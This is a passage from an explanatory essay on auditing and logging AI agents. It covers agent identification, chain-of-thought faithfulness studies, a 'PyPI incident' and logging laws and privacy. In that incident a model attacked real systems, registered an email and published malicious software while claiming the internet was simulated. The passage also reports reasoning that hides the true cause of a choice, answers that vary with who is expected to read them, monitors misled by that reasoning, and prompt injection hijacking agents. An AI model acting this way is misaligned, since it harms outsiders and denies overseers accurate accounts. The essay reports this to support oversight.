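Operators may prefer not to identify their agents, because a website that recognises an agent can also block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. As long as websites block the agents they can identify, the agents that most need identifying are the least likely to be labelled. Websites could change this by giving signed agents access that they deny to unsigned ones.

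Companies disclose little about the agents they already sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Most agents did not by default identify themselves as AI to the people and websites they dealt with. Because the survey covered only public documents, some companies may run tests and keep logs that they do not publish, but someone who receives a strange message can't consult those.

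### Whether a model's stated reasons are reliable

Unlike trading programs, many models write out their reasoning before they act. This "chain of thought" seems to supply the missing part of the audit trail, since it gives reasons in plain language at the time of the decision. Several experiments have tested whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The models often wrote a plausible argument for the suggested answer instead.

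METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found a more encouraging result with hints that took several steps to use. The model's written reasoning almost always showed that it had worked through those steps. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of how an agent carried out a complicated plan than of why it chose the plan.

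The PyPI incident provided a test outside the laboratory. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July, Anthropic relied on these statements when it reported that the model had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

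Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier events. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real for only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but the task it had already begun seems to have affected how it interpreted that evidence.

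Researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the package and made the surroundings look more real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of cases either way. If the belief in a simulation had been driving the decision, weakening that belief should have made the upload less likely. The model stopped pursuing its original route only when researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when researchers described the answer as a private note.

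These results are limited because other AI models graded most of the answers, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. They also found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading, but the reasons it gave could be wrong even if it believed them.

Unreliable reasons can also mislead the people or programs checking the log. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too. A monitor that looked only at the actions would have seen an agent search for cryptocurrency, register an email address and publish malicious software. Investigators should keep the stated reasoning because it may point them to the cause, but treat it as the model's own account and check it against what the model did.

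The company that trained the model usually holds both the record and the tools for interpreting it, as Fujitsu did with Horizon. Anthropic has partly corrected this by publishing the PyPI transcript and giving METR access to its staff and to other transcripts. It did so voluntarily, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must design them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists their contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each search began and ended, the database used, the data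 that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

The Act's duties depend on what a system is used for, whether or not it is an agent. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and marking exams, along with safety functions in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranked job applicants would generally be covered, while one that booked holidays would not. The Act also does not require a supplier to pass a reference number to the outside websites its system contacts, so it would not fix the break in the Philadelphia trace.

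None of these logging duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, which Savitt treated as the start of a wave of demand. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a company that kept its logs for only that long could already have deleted the evidence. American brokers must keep most of their records for three or six years.

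The United States has no general law that requires logging of AI agents' actions. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace, and suggests that brokers consider how to track agents' actions. FINRA's annual reports do not create new duties, though a broker's existing duties still apply when it uses an agent. Savitt therefore goes too far in describing the suggestion as an obligation to keep agents' decisions as formal records.

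California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip that went to a spam folder would not qualify.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. In a concept paper published that month, its cybersecurity centre asked how organisations could identify agents, limit their access and keep tamper-resistant logs that link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. NIST standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but they could provide the common format that every later rule would need.

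### The privacy objection to logging everything

An agent that manages someone's email reads messages from her doctor, her children's school and friends who never agreed to use AI. Logging everything the agent sees would copy all these messages into another database. Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail objected to its collecting names and addresses, and a full agent log would reveal far more.

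People other than hackers may also want the logs. In 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. That order ended in September, but the court later required OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

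One reply is to store a hash of each document instead of its content. A hash is a short code computed from the document, and it changes if anyone alters a single letter. The shared record would hold the hash, and the user or her provider would keep the document. In a dispute, anyone could use the hash to check that the document was the original. But if the content is short, such as a phone number, someone could work it out from the hash by trying every possibility. A lost document also can't be reconstructed from its hash, so the keeper would have to preserve the document as soon as someone complained, which Halifax did not do in Job's case.

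Companies could also log what agents do in more detail than what they read. Payments, deletions and messages to strangers are much rarer than page views, and they cause most of the harm to outsiders. But attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email to take control of an agent that reads it. If the log shows only that the agent then sent money to a stranger, an investigator can't tell whether the user, the model or the attacker was responsible. A reasonable compromise would be to keep what an agent read shortly before a serious action and delete the rest within days, though this would miss an instruction planted weeks earlier.

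Limiting access to the logs could make longer storage more acceptable, as it did for cockpit recordings. Chan and colleagues discuss the risk that monitoring AI agents would concentrate power in whoever held the information. That risk is a reason to leave the full logs with many separate operators and give investigators only the keys that connect them.

The objection is much weaker when agents work for the company that made them. The transcripts Anthropic searched came largely from its own tests and training, which involve few private messages. A developer could keep those records for years without monitoring its customers, and the websites its test agents visited could still learn who had been there.
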